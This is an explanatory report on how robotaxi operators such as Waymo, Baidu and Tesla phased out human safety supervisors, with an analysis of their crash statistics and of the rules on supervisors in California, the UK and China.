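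In 2017, Waymo began testing near Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat, and in 2020 it opened a driverless service to the public there. EVXL, an electric-vehicle blog, reports that Waymo documented more than 13 million test miles in California before receiving its commercial driverless permit there. That was enough to measure ordinary crashes, but about one-twentieth of the 275 million miles that RAND's analysis would require to assess deaths.

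By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. These are the company's own comparisons, but it publishes the underlying data, and peer-reviewed papers describe the methods.

The record supports Waymo's decision only in hindsight, because the cars drove these miles after the supervisors had left. Waymo says it instead judges readiness by its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular version of the system poses no unreasonable risk.

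Baidu, the Chinese technology company that runs the robotaxi service Apollo Go, moved supervisors to the passenger seat before removing them from the car. In April 2022, Beijing allowed it to carry the public with a supervisor in that seat and nobody at the wheel. That August, Wuhan and Chongqing allowed it to carry paying passengers with nobody from the company on board. Baidu kept remote staff who could take over the driving.

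### Tesla's monitors and crash record

Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* (Jacobs) counts nine crashes in roughly 500,000 miles between July and November 2025, or one per 55,000 miles. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critical newsletter that draws on federal crash reports, reports that Tesla began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026.

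Motorhead counts 43 crashes from July 2025 to September 2026, 19 with a monitor on board and 24 without. The vehicles without monitors had driven nearly 2 million miles, or about 83,000 miles per crash. The split may be slightly off, because AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, an article written with AI, says a monitor was on board in an August crash that other coverage describes as driverless.

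The software, the cities and the mix of trips changed between the two periods, and Electrek notes that there are no figures on how many crashes the monitors prevented. These rates therefore don't show that the monitors had no effect or made things worse.

Comparisons with human drivers also need care. Jacobs uses a human rate of one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, which counts a collision between two cars once. According to Waymo's data page, a fleet counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the fair comparison is crashed vehicles per mile. Nationally, that rate is about one per 300,000 miles. Companies also have to report far smaller collisions than drivers report to the police. In the 43 Tesla reports, the median speed before the crash was 1 mph and the highest was 29 mph, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*.

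Tesla's own safety report looks much better, but its injury count includes only crashes in which the robotaxi made the first contact. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* describes 3.1 million miles without a monitor by 18 October 2026, with no injuries by that count. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have caused 9.1 injury crashes. The count leaves out a crash in which another vehicle pushed an SUV into a stopped robotaxi and the SUV's occupant went to hospital.

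On that definition, luck is very unlikely to explain the result. A fleet that caused injuries at the rate Tesla estimates for human drivers would have about a 1 in 9,000 chance of a record this good. But the record covers only about 1% of the distance needed to assess the death rate, and most of the driving was at low speeds. In December 2026 Tesla claimed more than 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it wasn't clear whether these included supervised driving, so they can't simply be added to the driverless record.

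The Tesla Cybercabs that began carrying passengers in Austin in early September 2026 have no steering wheel, so a person can't take over by hand. A day later, the US road safety regulator was evaluating the rollout (Stanciuc, 2026, *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout*). Passengers can press a stop button, but nobody has asked them to watch the road. Elsewhere, Tesla still tests Cybercabs with a driver and a steering wheel. UA.News reports that four of these test cars crashed in September 2026, one at 53 mph on a highway. Tesla withheld the crash descriptions, so outsiders can't tell whether the supervisors missed a failure.

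### Where the rules put the supervisor

California requires separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment, so two companies on the same street can follow different rules about whether a person must be at the wheel. A company that tests without a driver must keep a communication link between the vehicle and remote staff. Motorhead notes that Waymo and Zoox can offer paid driverless rides in California, but Tesla can't. Tesla's cars in the San Francisco Bay Area therefore keep a human driver, while its vehicles in Texas run without one.

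The United Kingdom's code of practice for trials allows the supervisor to be inside or outside the vehicle, but they must be ready and able to take control. Remote monitoring can meet that condition if the link is good enough. Remote assistance on request probably can't, because nobody is watching until the vehicle requests help.

China's transport ministry published trial guidelines in December 2023 that require a person on board most automated taxis. Fully automated taxis may use remote supervisors in designated areas if the city government agrees, with at least one supervisor for every three vehicles. In the illustration above, a supervisor with three vehicles was busy with another vehicle about 10% of the time, so the ratio limits divided attention but does not eliminate it.

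Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government planned to implement fully in the second half of 2027, vehicles that need no supervisor must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is stricter than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at a phone. It is also harder to check. According to Waymo's data page, crash records show which drivers were impaired, but there are no reliable figures for how many miles unimpaired drivers travel, so nobody can yet calculate their crash rate directly.
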